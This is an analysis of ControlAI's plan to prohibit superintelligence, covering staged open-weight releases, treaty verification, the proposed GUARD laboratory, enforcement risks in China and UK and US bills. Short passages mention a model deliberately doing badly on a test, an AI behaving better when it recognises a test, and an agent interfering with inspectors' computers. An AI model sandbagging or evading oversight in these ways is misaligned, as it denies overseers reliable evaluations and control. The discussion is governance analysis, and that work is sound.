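Some proposals would replace the choice between open and closed models with a series of steps. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety and the risks of the context. Thinking Machines combines staged releases with safety testing and support for defenders, to give defenders time to prepare before a model becomes freely available.

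A regulator could apply this to the company with the 10^26 FLOP model. The company would first offer the model only through its own servers, where it could watch for misuse, and then give the weights to security researchers and a few licensed customers under contract. Meanwhile, testers would try to remove the safeguards and teach the model dangerous skills, to find out what people could do with it if the weights were public. If the testers failed, and defenders had dealt with the problems that arose, the company could apply to publish the weights.

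These stages would fit ControlAI's plan quite well, and would produce much better evidence than a safety case written before anyone had used the model. They would also let the regulator approve publication once models of similar ability were already common and had done little harm. But a leak from an early recipient could end the process, so the recipients' contracts would need strict security rules. Publishing the weights would still be irreversible, however carefully the company had taken the earlier steps.

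### How much time a national rule would buy

AISI's July 2026 study suggests roughly how long one country could delay the spread of dangerous abilities by restricting its own developers. The institute compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the longer tests, which included a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. Through most of 2025, open models had been six to ten months behind closed ones.

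AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The study covers only hacking and does not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that made unusually large advances in April.

The gap in general ability is similar but has not been shrinking. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimate that it has averaged four months since January on Epoch AI's index, compared with three in an October 2025 analysis.

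Suppose the US adopted ControlAI's rules and stopped an American company from publishing a model as good as the best closed ones. If foreign developers kept publishing at the current pace, an equally capable open model would appear about four to seven months later, so blocking the release would gain roughly that much time at most. It would gain no time if the American model were no better than Chinese models already online, which has often been the case. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, while a Qwen model that Alibaba published 11 days earlier scores 145.8.

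A national ceiling on training could erase the lead. Open models are four to seven months behind a frontier that keeps moving. If American companies stopped at the ceiling, foreign developers could reach it within months and then pass it. Their progress might slow without better American models to learn from. Amodei believes distillation keeps Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier, and he wants governments to stop industrial-scale distillation and the sale of powerful chips to China. Those measures could lengthen the delay more than a rule against domestic publication would.

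Even a gap of a few months can be useful. AISI describes it as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. A bank could use four months to fix serious flaws in its software, but that would be little help against a new biological weapon if Amodei is right that defences take years.

A rule that restricted only American publishers would probably also send more customers to their Chinese competitors. BetaKit reports that US companies' use of cheaper Chinese models has risen sharply in 2026. Four to seven months is about 2 or 3 percent of the 20 years ControlAI wants, so most of the remaining time would have to come from other countries adopting similar rules. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* describes China as betting on the opposite policy, spreading its technology as widely as possible. Amodei says even mandatory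 testing would have to include China to be effective, and thinks limited cooperation may be possible because the Chinese government also has reason to fear biological weapons made with AI.

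## Setting up the international body and keeping states in it

If one country adopted ControlAI's rules by itself, it would delay the spread of dangerous models by only a few months, and its own companies would bear the cost. Phase 1 of *A Narrow Path* would extend the rules to other countries, which would sign a treaty, admit inspectors from an International AI Safety Commission, and run a joint laboratory called the Global Unit for AI Research and Development (GUARD).

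### From national bans to a treaty

The treaty would commit its members to the Phase 0 rules, including the ban on AI that improves other AI and the licences for large training runs. Each member would keep its own regulator. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Miotti said the Commission would make sure that every country has a licensing regime and enforces the safety conditions. A government would therefore have to put these rules into national law before it could comply with the treaty.

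Two of the plan's authors, Tolga Bilge and Miotti, had drafted treaties before. Bilge's Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation already included a commission and a joint laboratory. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, borrowed from Bilge's treaty and from the treaties on nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed such proposals and list thresholds from 10^21 FLOP in Miotti and Wasil's treaty to 10^25 in one from the campaign group PauseAI. *A Narrow Path* starts regulating at 10^25, ten thousand times the threshold in Miotti and Wasil's treaty a year earlier. A higher threshold should make a treaty easier to negotiate, since it affects far fewer companies and countries.

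Members would also have to interpret the rules the same way. Miotti expects courts to decide how much a model may help to develop its successor. If American courts allowed researchers to use coding agents and Chinese courts did not, Chinese companies would complain, with good reason, that the treaty handicapped them. The treaty would therefore need a single court or expert panel whose rulings would bind every member.

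Some scholars would begin with a framework convention, which sets broad aims and leaves the details to later agreements called protocols. This lets states join before settling the hardest questions. The UN climate convention is the best-known example. Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos, whose work Scholefield and colleagues discuss, favour this approach but warn that such a convention could be too broad. They would therefore list the protocols at the start, with dates for negotiating them.

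A convention without protocols would do little to advance ControlAI's plan, because companies could keep training larger models while governments argued about the limit. A narrow agreement between the US and China on that limit would be a more useful first step, and PauseAI also puts those two countries first. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an inspection agency and a chip agreement modelled on nuclear institutions, but predicts that governments will move towards them in small steps that build on existing work.

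### What the Commission would inspect

Miotti's Commission would monitor the world's stock of AI computing power, much as nuclear inspectors monitor uranium. It would also check that governments were enforcing the safety conditions. It would help members check on one another too, since few governments would rely on an international agency alone for information about a rival. Miotti described this approach as "always trust, but verify", but added that states should sometimes verify without trusting.

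Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification by feasibility. The table puts the most feasible first:

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customs and financial records | Who bought AI chips and where they went | Customs officers never see chips that a country makes for itself |
| Satellite and infrared images, electricity use | Where large data centres are | Small sites look ordinary, and nobody can see what the chips are computing |
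| Inspections on site | How many chips a site has and what its records contain | The host country must let the inspectors in |
| Mechanisms inside the chips | Whether a training run has a licence and how much computation it uses | Nobody has yet made them reliable enough |

With the first three, the Commission could enforce a limit on the size of data centres. It would learn much less about whether a company was using one model to build the next, because the evidence is in the company's logs and code. A government would have to show these to foreign inspectors, some of whom might report to its main rival, and could reasonably fear that the inspectors would learn how to build a better model.

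Scholefield and colleagues report that an AI safety institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so institutes would have to accept one another's results. The US would then have to trust a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and vice versa. Joint teams could reduce this problem by watching each test on the host's own machines without copying anything.

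The treaty could also let a member demand an inspection when it suspected cheating. The Chemical Weapons Convention has had such a procedure since 1997, but no member used it in the first 25 years. A government that accuses a rival and finds nothing looks foolish and invites an accusation in return. Routine inspections of every large site would be better, because no government would have to accuse another to start one.

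Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a different scheme, in which the US and China audit each other directly. Each would keep nearly all its chips at declared sites, where the other's auditors would check that the monitoring technology was working and that nobody had tampered with it. Auditors in the chip factories would make sure new chips went to the same sites. The US could then be confident that it could audit at least 98.5 percent of China's chips.

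The other 1.5 percent could still be a lot of chips. If China had the equivalent of a million H100s, 1.5 percent would be 15,000, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP, the amount *A Narrow Path* reportedly prohibits, in a little over five years. That is a comfortable margin with today's training methods, but it would shrink as the methods improved.

### Verification on the chip

Miotti calls monitoring by the chip itself the "gold standard" for mutual verification. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio is among those working on it. The chip would check that a training run was authorised and that the developer's licence was still valid, and would measure how much computation it used. Miotti thinks this would give inspectors much more visibility than they have over nuclear material.

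Docker thought the mechanism might be possible because so few companies control the chip supply chain. ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures the chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI. Governments could require these three to build the mechanism into new products. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the owners of existing chips might have to modify or retire them. Chinese chipmakers would also have to take part, and China would need to be sure that a mechanism in an American chip could not be used to spy on it or switch off its data centres. The United States and China would probably have to design the mechanism together.

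On-chip metering is not yet good enough for this. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, international proposals also depend on cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules and on ways to verify this without exposing private data, but neither is ready. Miotti would set up the institutions first, with inspectors arriving "with a suit and with a bag" if necessary, and add better tools later.

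### GUARD as an incentive and an outlet

GUARD would do the AI research that Miotti considers riskiest but potentially most beneficial, under the kind of security governments use for military secrets. Its scientists could take this research further than any private company could. Once they had proved a result safe, member states could use it to work on scientific problems or automate some kinds of labour. This would give countries a reason to join, and give those who wanted to advance AI further a supervised place to do it.

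Docker asked why a country like Nigeria would sign, since it might expect its economy to grow faster if it stayed out and used powerful models freely. Miotti replied that superintelligence would endanger Nigeria as much as anyone, and that GUARD would add a positive reason to cooperate. Docker doubted that Nigeria would receive the benefits, because a fundamental advance in AI can usually be used for both good and bad purposes. Miotti agreed that misuse was a risk and said GUARD might therefore share some results only with member governments.

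This weakens the incentive. The most valuable results would often be the easiest to misuse, so Nigeria might wait years for them, and the countries with the most influence over GUARD would decide when it received them. The treaty could promise something more definite, such as the right to use GUARD's models through a supervised service. Nigerian scientists could then use a powerful model to search for new drugs without holding its weights, and GUARD could withdraw access if something went wrong.

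GUARD would offer very little to a company that wanted to publish a powerful model. It would own the most advanced models and have strong reasons not to publish their weights, and the company could not legally train anything comparable. GUARD could probably publish the weights of some narrow systems, but hardly those of a general-purpose one.

GUARD also needs limits, or it could build the superintelligence the treaty is meant to prevent. In Bilge's earlier treaty, only the joint laboratory could train models above 10^23 FLOP, and even the laboratory could not exceed 2.5 × 10^25. Scholefield and colleagues reject any exemption for an international laboratory. They have a good point, since ownership by many governments does not make a model easier to control. But a laboratory held to the same limits as companies has less to offer its members. One compromise would be to let GUARD train larger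 models than companies can, under the same bans and with the same safety justification required.

Deciding who controls the laboratory is just as difficult. One commenter on Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty saw no way to tell others that a technology was too dangerous for them but that a more responsible group would build it. Countries that only received GUARD's results could raise the same objection. They would need a vote on its research and places for their own scientists. Those places could also help the Commission, which will need inspectors from many countries who understand frontier models, because GUARD could train them.

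A reader of ControlAI's launch post suggested letting GUARD sell shares and subscriptions to make the plan more acceptable to industry and GUARD more productive. Subscriptions could fit the supervised service quite well. Selling shares would be a mistake, because investors would press GUARD to release products sooner, and the plan is supposed to protect it from that pressure.

### How far the nuclear comparison goes

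Miotti models the Commission on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which he thinks works fairly well. Like nuclear technology, AI has both civilian and military uses. The IAEA also shows that rival states will admit foreign inspectors to sites that matter to their security.

The IAEA's strictest inspections apply to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which include the US and China, choose which of their facilities it can inspect. The AI Commission would have to start with the US and China, because most of the leading developers are there, and it would be asking both for more access than they have ever given the IAEA.

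The nuclear system also took a long time to build. A UN conference approved the IAEA's statute in 1956, 11 years after the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty expanded the agency's mandate only in 1968. If governments also took 23 years to build a system for AI, they would finish well after the latest date ControlAI forecasts for superintelligence.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews scholars who raise this problem of speed. Some also point out that governments do not agree on the risks of AI the way they agreed on the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several overlapping institutions may emerge instead of one agency. This arrangement would be enough for sharing research, but a company could exploit any gap between two inspectorates.

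The comparison is weaker for AI agents because, as Miotti concedes, they act on their own. He would think of such an agent as an adversary, or as a fleet of analysts working inside a computer. Unlike uranium, an AI might recognise a test and behave better during it, and an agent good at hacking might interfere with the Commission's own computers.

The difference also affects deterrence. A country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without using them, and its rivals can deter it by keeping some too. If Miotti is right that nobody could control a superintelligence, no country could hold one in reserve, and building one would be as dangerous for its owner as for everyone else. A government that believed this would have a strong selfish reason to obey the treaty, but one that thought it could keep control would see a decisive weapon and have a strong reason to cheat. The treaty therefore depends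 on persuading governments of ControlAI's central claim that superintelligence can't be controlled. Nuclear treaties never depended on persuasion to the same extent, since everyone could see what a bomb would do.

Docker raised the common objection that nobody can enforce international law against powerful states. Besides the IAEA, Miotti cited the ban on biological weapons, which has kept their use rare even though a few countries have broken it, and the rapid spread of bans on human cloning. These examples show that countries can give up a technology that might have been useful to them, but they are weaker evidence that compliance can be verified. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining it.

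Miotti's main answer is that the alternatives are worse. If countries don't cooperate, one of them will eventually have to stop the others by force, and using force against a nuclear power could lead to nuclear war. He wants governments to try cooperation first, and he would sanction members that broke the rules.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting the development of superintelligence, proposes lower compute thresholds in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of the upper level in *A Narrow Path*, and require monitoring of those above 10^22. Members would first use diplomacy and sanctions to enforce the treaty, but could go on to disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

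### How the rules could fail inside China

*A Narrow Path* relies on national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making". An analyst who took part in Apart Research's 2025 sprint on ControlAI's policies thought this unrealistic for China, and examined how Phase 0 might fail there after the government had signed a treaty. Because the study draws on China's experience in other industries, it is better evidence of what could go wrong than of how likely each failure is.

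The first weakness is the regulator, which national leaders, local governments and companies can all pressure. In the analyst's scenario, a regulator follows the treaty at first, then makes small concessions, such as leaving part of a training run out of a report or accepting a test on which a model deliberately did badly. Eventually a company comes close to superintelligence, and the regulator either does not know or is helping to hide it.

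The analyst cites China's attempts in the early 2000s to regulate the electricity industry independently, and the share sale that Ant Group, a financial technology company, planned for 2020. A 2025 report on AI safety in China also found that the two main AI regulators enforced rules in campaigns, selectively and unevenly.

The Ant case counts partly in the treaty's favour. Two days before trading was due to start, the authorities halted what would have been the largest share sale in history, which shows that a Chinese regulator can act against a powerful company when the leadership wants it to. The greater danger to the treaty is that the leadership might change its mind.

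The analyst would have the treaty require competence, transparency and outside checks instead of independence. China's civil nuclear industry already has these to a reasonable degree. The IAEA inspects it alongside two Chinese agencies, even though both belong to ministries led by the Communist Party. This is a practical model for the Commission, but China's leaders may well guard their best AI more closely than their civilian reactors.

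Chinese local governments could obstruct enforcement even if Beijing was sincere. Their officials earn promotion through growth, investment and prestige, so they have reason to protect a successful local company. They might help it shape its safety assessments, limit what the regulator learns and delay inspections.

Something similar happened during China's campaign against air pollution from 2013 to 2017. Local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their factories, until Beijing bypassed them with its own inspection teams. The analyst thinks local governments might also favour iFlytek, an AI company in Anhui province, and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou. The same incentives could affect checks on cloud customers and chip shipments, because those also depend on local cooperation.

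The analyst suggests offering local authorities equipment, training and standard procedures. This would be useful in itself and would give international staff a polite reason to be there. Greater involvement by the central government and the Party might also help, since researchers have linked Party participation to more transparent food safety regulation. The analyst is unsure about this second proposal because it would make regulators even less independent. It would also add little protection if the central government decided to cheat, so the treaty should also keep foreign inspectors at the largest sites.

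The third weakness is the reliance on companies' internal oversight. *A Narrow Path* expects companies to have internal review boards and compliance training, as Western drug and nuclear companies do. The analyst doubts that such boards would restrain a Chinese technology company facing fierce competition, thin profits and weak legal liability. The online retailer Pinduoduo released apps that exploited flaws in Android phones to collect users' data and interfere with rival apps, and its internal oversight did not prevent this. An AI company might likewise train several models below the licensing threshold, some on smuggled chips, and merge them after passing a basic audit.

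The analyst accepts that this could happen in any country. American companies have had serious failures of internal oversight too. The technical remedies would be much the same everywhere. Chips could record samples of a model's weights during training, and inspectors could compare them with the developer's account of the run. Chipmakers would also have to protect the chips against tampering. In China this would require cooperation from officials, data centre operators, and manufacturers such as Huawei and SMIC. The analyst thinks the Party committees already inside many companies could help enforce the rules, provided the Party wanted the treaty to succeed.

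The last weakness is that China's interests could change. China still struggles to make the most advanced chips in large numbers, so it has reason to comply to keep its access to foreign markets. Once it could make enough of its own, it would have less to lose by breaking the treaty. The US is already in that position. In the analyst's scenario, one of the two countries starts backing a laboratory with military links that ignores the rules, the other responds by backing one of its own, and the treaty collapses.

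*A Narrow Path* deals with defection by states in Phase 1, but the analyst wants incentives in place from the start. Sanctions and trade restrictions would penalize states that left. Members would get advanced chips with built-in monitoring, senior positions at GUARD and exclusive use of the best models that had passed safety tests. They would also promise to share some of the gains if one of them built a safe and very profitable general AI.

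Of these, chips are probably the most persuasive offer for China now, but they will lose value as China's own chip industry improves. Offering them also conflicts with Amodei's wish to stop selling powerful chips to China. Export controls may slow Chinese developers in the meantime, but they give China a stronger reason to become self-sufficient, which would leave the US with much less to bargain with. If the US wants to trade chips for inspections, it should do so while China still needs the chips.

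The analyst does not conclude that an agreement with China is impossible, and warns that calling it impossible could make it harder to reach. Modest changes would fix some of the problems, and a central government that truly supported the treaty could impose it on companies more easily than many democracies. The analyst also thinks the US and its leading AI companies may be the greater obstacle for now.

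### Reasons to join and reasons to stay

In another project from the Apart Research sprint, Giftson T also concluded that states needed more reasons to sign the treaty, and the sprint's reviewer agreed that Phase 0 gave them too few. Giftson T also found the licensing framework inequitable and unprepared for rare, extreme events, and proposed oversight starting in the chip factories, but conceded that even these changes would not guarantee 20 years without superintelligence.

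Much of the problem is timing. In Phase 0, a country accepts bans that may cost its companies money, but the main reward, access to GUARD's results, arrives only in Phase 1. Few governments would find that attractive. They could negotiate the rewards alongside the first national laws, so that each country knew what it would receive before giving anything up. Some benefits could also start before GUARD existed, such as help setting up a regulator or cheap access to existing models.

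Scholefield and colleagues consider three incentives: joint research, sharing benefits, and trade. They find the last two the most promising, which counts mildly against ControlAI's emphasis on GUARD, its proposed joint research lab. Sharing benefits could also suit the leading countries, because their companies would gain customers. They cite research showing that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include means of enforcement.

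One proposal in the review, by Robert Trager and others, would create an organisation to certify that countries meet international AI standards. To keep their certificates, countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would give Nigeria a much clearer reason to join than the hope of future discoveries, since staying out could cut it off from products it already used. The threat would be strong only if both the US and China took part, because otherwise an excluded country could buy from whichever stayed out.

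Trade restrictions would also work poorly against open-weight models. A country outside the treaty could keep using models that developers had already published, and its own developers could publish new ones for people in member states to download. Members would have to block those downloads, which would be intrusive and easy to evade, or persuade that country's government to stop the publication.

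## Getting the plan adopted by governments

The national laws and the treaty both need a government willing to start them. In March 2025, five months after publishing *A Narrow Path*, ControlAI began a campaign to win governments over. Under its *The Direct Institutional Plan* (DIP), campaigners first design policies that target superintelligence and the technologies leading to it. They then inform everyone involved in democratic decisions, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and try to persuade each one to take a position. *Designing the DIP* explains that ControlAI found other plans incomplete, secretive, slow and undemocratic.

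In its British brief, ControlAI reminded ministers that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had said Labour would make the AI companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The government had also promised to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, so ControlAI proposed making the institute the regulator. For countries without their own brief, ControlAI wrote a generic one proposing the same licences. Its *How to Help* gives supporters in those countries an email template to contact their representatives.

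The US government had made no such promises, but it did ask the public for ideas for its AI Action Plan. ControlAI's *2025 AI Action Plan Comments* (2025) proposed bans and licences, which the White House did not adopt. The final plan, published in July 2025, aimed to remove regulation and encouraged companies to release open-weight models.

### What lawmakers signed

ControlAI's support grew quickly, but the published numbers count very different levels of commitment:

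| Date | Number | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | More than 100 UK lawmakers | Signed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI |
| March 2026 | 279 lawmakers, and more than 90 US congressional offices | Received a briefing from ControlAI |
| 2026, under Andy Burnham's government | More than 125 UK parliamentarians | Belonged to the coalition calling for binding regulation |
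| 11 September 2026 | More than 70 MPs and peers | Asked Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban on superintelligence |

The December statement, quoted in The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*, warned that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It asked the government to keep its promise of binding regulation but did not mention a ban or a licence. Miotti told the newspaper that countries should prohibit superintelligence, but the signatories had not asked for that. A lawmaker who wanted only compulsory testing could have signed.

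The September letter is much better evidence of support for the plan's main aim. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, and came from the Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National parties, among others. Parliament has 650 MPs and more than 700 peers, so about one member in 20 signed.

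Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026) also credits the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. In Canada and Germany, where ControlAI had one employee in each country, the number of lawmakers it had briefed rose from about 50 to more than 100 in two months. The briefings show only that lawmakers listened, but those who sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for lawmakers outside Britain call for an international regime to prohibit superintelligence, which goes further than the British statement did.

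*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* compares the campaign's recruitment of British lawmakers with that of eight other campaigns, taking into account their staffing and starting advantages. One of the eight, Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, suggests how much support a successful campaign may need. About 400 MPs, well over half the House of Commons, signed a motion for a climate law before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008.

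### Debates and a shutdown power

In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, one peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development on British soil and champion an international ban (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). When the Lords returned to the subject three weeks later, a speaker cited weapons treaties and the Warnock committee, which proposed a 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos before the science had reached that point (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 29th January 2026*, 2026).

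Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research is a good precedent for the licences in *A Narrow Path*. Parliament made the limit law in 1990 and created an authority to license research within it. But a limit on AI would be harder to enforce than one counted in days, because nobody can yet measure how close an AI is to superintelligence.

In March, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or hosted AI models in a catastrophic emergency. The power would not cover downloaded copies of models. One reader of the 2024 plan had wanted the government to have an off switch like this. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the amendment could be the first law to define superintelligence.

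The government remained non-committal. In Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), a minister promises to legislate "where necessary" without stifling innovation. When peers asked about AI legislation in July, the government pointed to a "regulation for growth Bill", according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Two bills to ban superintelligence

On 8 September 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, helped with the text, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that bills from individual members very rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support.

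In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed their own ban that month. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The table compares both bills with ControlAI's earlier proposals, using the published draft of the British bill.

| | *A Narrow Path* and the 2025 brief | ControlAI's British draft | Sanders–Casar bill |
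|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of superintelligence | Exceeds human ability across many tasks | Could overpower or evade the state | Matches human ability across many tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Large training runs | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | No licence or threshold | Pause, then federal approval before deployment |
| AI that does AI research | Ban | Ban unless people approve each important stage | Ban on any system able to automate or greatly accelerate it |
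| Model weights | No specific rule on publication | Confiscation after a conviction | Possession illegal if the model has a forbidden trait |
| Longest prison sentence | Not specified | Life | 20 years |

ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* defines superintelligence by its ability to damage national security through defeating or subverting the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. This definition suits a campaign about national security, but it changes which systems are illegal. An AI that could do every office job would break the 2024 plan's rule but would be legal under the bill if it posed no threat to these institutions.

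The draft keeps part of the compute licence. Large suppliers of computing power would have to record who uses it, how much and for what purpose. But they would not need permission to operate, and the draft would not limit the size of data centres or training runs.

Developers would have to take precautions against an AI becoming materially better at doing any of four things without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money and developing dangerous technology. Deliberately improving one of these skills would count as facilitating superintelligence, even if the developer intended some benefit. A security company that trained an AI to find weaknesses in its customers' networks could face the same charge as a company openly building superintelligence.

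The draft also moves the burden of argument from developers to the government. The home secretary would have to explain to Parliament which threats the precautions address, why they should work, and why they restrict no more than necessary. That would make the regulator more accountable, but a developer could follow every precaution without having to show that its finished model was safe.

The draft is clearer than the 2024 plan on AI research. It would prohibit work towards letting AI do a substantial part of this research with "material autonomy", meaning that the AI influences goals, designs or methods that no person has approved in advance. Researchers could still use a coding assistant to carry out their own designs. The rule would cover AI chip design, which Miotti had said would be legal. Its main weakness is that it does not rule out approval for show. ControlAI disregards "nominal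 or perfunctory" human involvement when it defines the four dangerous skills, but it does not apply this test to the approval of research.

Inspectors could test a model without letting its developer watch, which would make it harder for the developer to train its next model to pass the tests. The draft, like the brief, has no procedure for appealing orders to stop work, although a company could seek judicial review.

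### What the bills would mean for open weights

The British draft does not make publishing weights an offence. A developer could publish a model with little ability in the four dangerous skills, however much computation went into it. But deliberately making a model much better at hacking would break the law even if the developer never published it.

It is unclear whether a developer would be convicted if it took the precautions but found that the model had become better at hacking anyway. Prosecutors would have to show that the developer was reckless about the risk of superintelligence, and its decision to publish the weights might help them do so. The home secretary could order the developer to take the files down, and after a conviction a court would have to confiscate relevant weights and any copies, but neither power would do much about copies that other people had downloaded. The draft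 also exempts work done entirely abroad, so foreign developers could keep publishing models for people in Britain to download.

The Sanders–Casar bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would reach further. It includes systems that people could "easily" modify to match human ability, so a publisher would have to consider how others could modify its model. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of six "precursor" traits. If courts read "possess" in its ordinary sense, keeping a downloaded copy of such a model would be illegal. Enforcing that would require much of the surveillance that Miotti hopes to avoid.

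A milder Senate bill from 2025 addresses publication more directly. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, developers above a compute threshold would have to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deploying a model, or pay at least $1 million for each day of violation. The bill counts releasing an open-source system as deployment. ControlAI could easily borrow this definition, which would at least make clear to publishers that the deployment rules apply to them.

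### Why ControlAI opposes a data-centre ban

In 2026, ControlAI's advice to the US also moved away from the original Phase 0. Leahy and Alfour distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, which include computing power and existing AI systems. They want each country to ban superintelligence immediately, even if others don't, because an uncontrollable system would threaten the country that built it. But precursors have military, scientific and economic uses, and a country that restricted them on its own would weaken itself. Leahy and Alfour would therefore regulate precursors through agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined.

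They also doubt that halting data centre construction would stop AI from advancing. They cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train originally, whereas training an equivalent today costs about $73. Companies could invest in more efficient training and use their existing data centres, or build new ones abroad.

Sanders disagrees about AI data centres. He and Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a separate bill that would stop companies from building or upgrading them until Congress passes a safety law (*Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*).

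Waiting for other countries avoids the problem of a government limiting itself alone, which Miotti conceded in 2024. But it shortens breakout time, which is how long a company would need to break the ban. Until enough countries joined, American companies could accumulate as much computing power as they could afford, and one that decided to break the ban might need weeks instead of years. The ban would then depend almost entirely on detecting what companies were doing inside their data centres.

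ControlAI's draft British law would restrict precursors before a treaty is in place. Britain would give up less than the US by going first, since American companies do most frontier development. Sobel's supporters hope a British law would help start negotiations.

Leahy and Alfour are blunter about open models than ControlAI was in its briefs. They list open-source releases among the ways American AI companies have undermined national security, and point out that nobody would let Lockheed Martin make its weapons freely available to the public. But they offer no rule for which models a developer may publish.

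The campaign still stresses the prohibition, limits on automated AI research, monitoring of computing power and a treaty with verification. The British draft leaves out the three licences, the numerical thresholds and GUARD. It also drops the 20-year period, so the ban would last until Parliament repealed it.

### Whether a long ban is politically possible

An open-ended ban is simpler to campaign for than one with a fixed term, but no legislature can guarantee that either will last. A twenty-year ban would span five US presidential terms and at least four British parliaments, and any of those governments could try to repeal it. ControlAI would have to persuade each new government to keep the ban while the affected companies pointed to its costs.

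In their July 2026 plan for the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo, Larsen and four others propose a delay of perhaps a decade. That would demand less of future governments and seems more realistic politically. It would be enough only if researchers learned to control superintelligence sooner than ControlAI expects.

The forum reader who found many of the introduction's claims poorly supported agreed with much of *A Narrow Path*, but weak sources give opponents an easy way to dismiss a proposal without discussing its policies. ControlAI's later campaign relies more on warnings from scientists and company leaders, which the reader had found better supported.

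Another reader wanted a less demanding plan without the ban on AI improving AI. In the US, that ban may now be the part that can most easily win support. Reason reports that Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement the day after METR published its estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Casar then proposed a "skinny bill" on that subject alone, which he thought might attract some Republicans. A short bill would be easier to pass than a full licensing system, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much help from AI to allow in AI development.

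Few hostile critics address *A Narrow Path* by name. Microsoft's open-weights letter and Brookings' criticism of licensing both had other targets. *Reason*'s attack on the Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a hostile review of what ControlAI now wants.

Reason mainly objects that the bill would punish developers for what AI might do instead of harm it has done. One trait the bill forbids is the ability to automate AI research. Its sponsors have said today's models can do this, so the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. It also doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and its criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

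These objections apply only partly to ControlAI's draft, which defines automated research in detail and would not make an existing model illegal just for being good at hacking. But a company that deliberately made the next version better at hacking could be committing a crime, and recklessness would also be enough for a conviction. Parliament could reduce the problem by exempting supervised defensive security work and setting a measurable limit for each skill.

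Other lawmakers may support regulation but prioritize different harms. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) describes British legislators as caught between preventing a future catastrophe and addressing present harms, such as AI's effects on mental health. A ban on superintelligence would do little about present harms, so ControlAI has to compete for parliamentary time with other advocates of stricter AI rules.

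### Britain and the United States in late 2026

The British government refused to support Sobel's bill. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government was still "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks. A few weeks later, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain had effectively banned superintelligence already. He argued that the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

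John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer that trains on copyrighted work without permission risks a civil claim from the copyright owners, which is different from a ban on training. The lack of data centres is not much of a barrier either, because researchers in Britain, where Google DeepMind has its London headquarters, can direct a training run abroad. ControlAI's draft would cover such work if a substantial part of the technical or organisational steps happened in Britain, although a company could avoid it by moving the whole project overseas.

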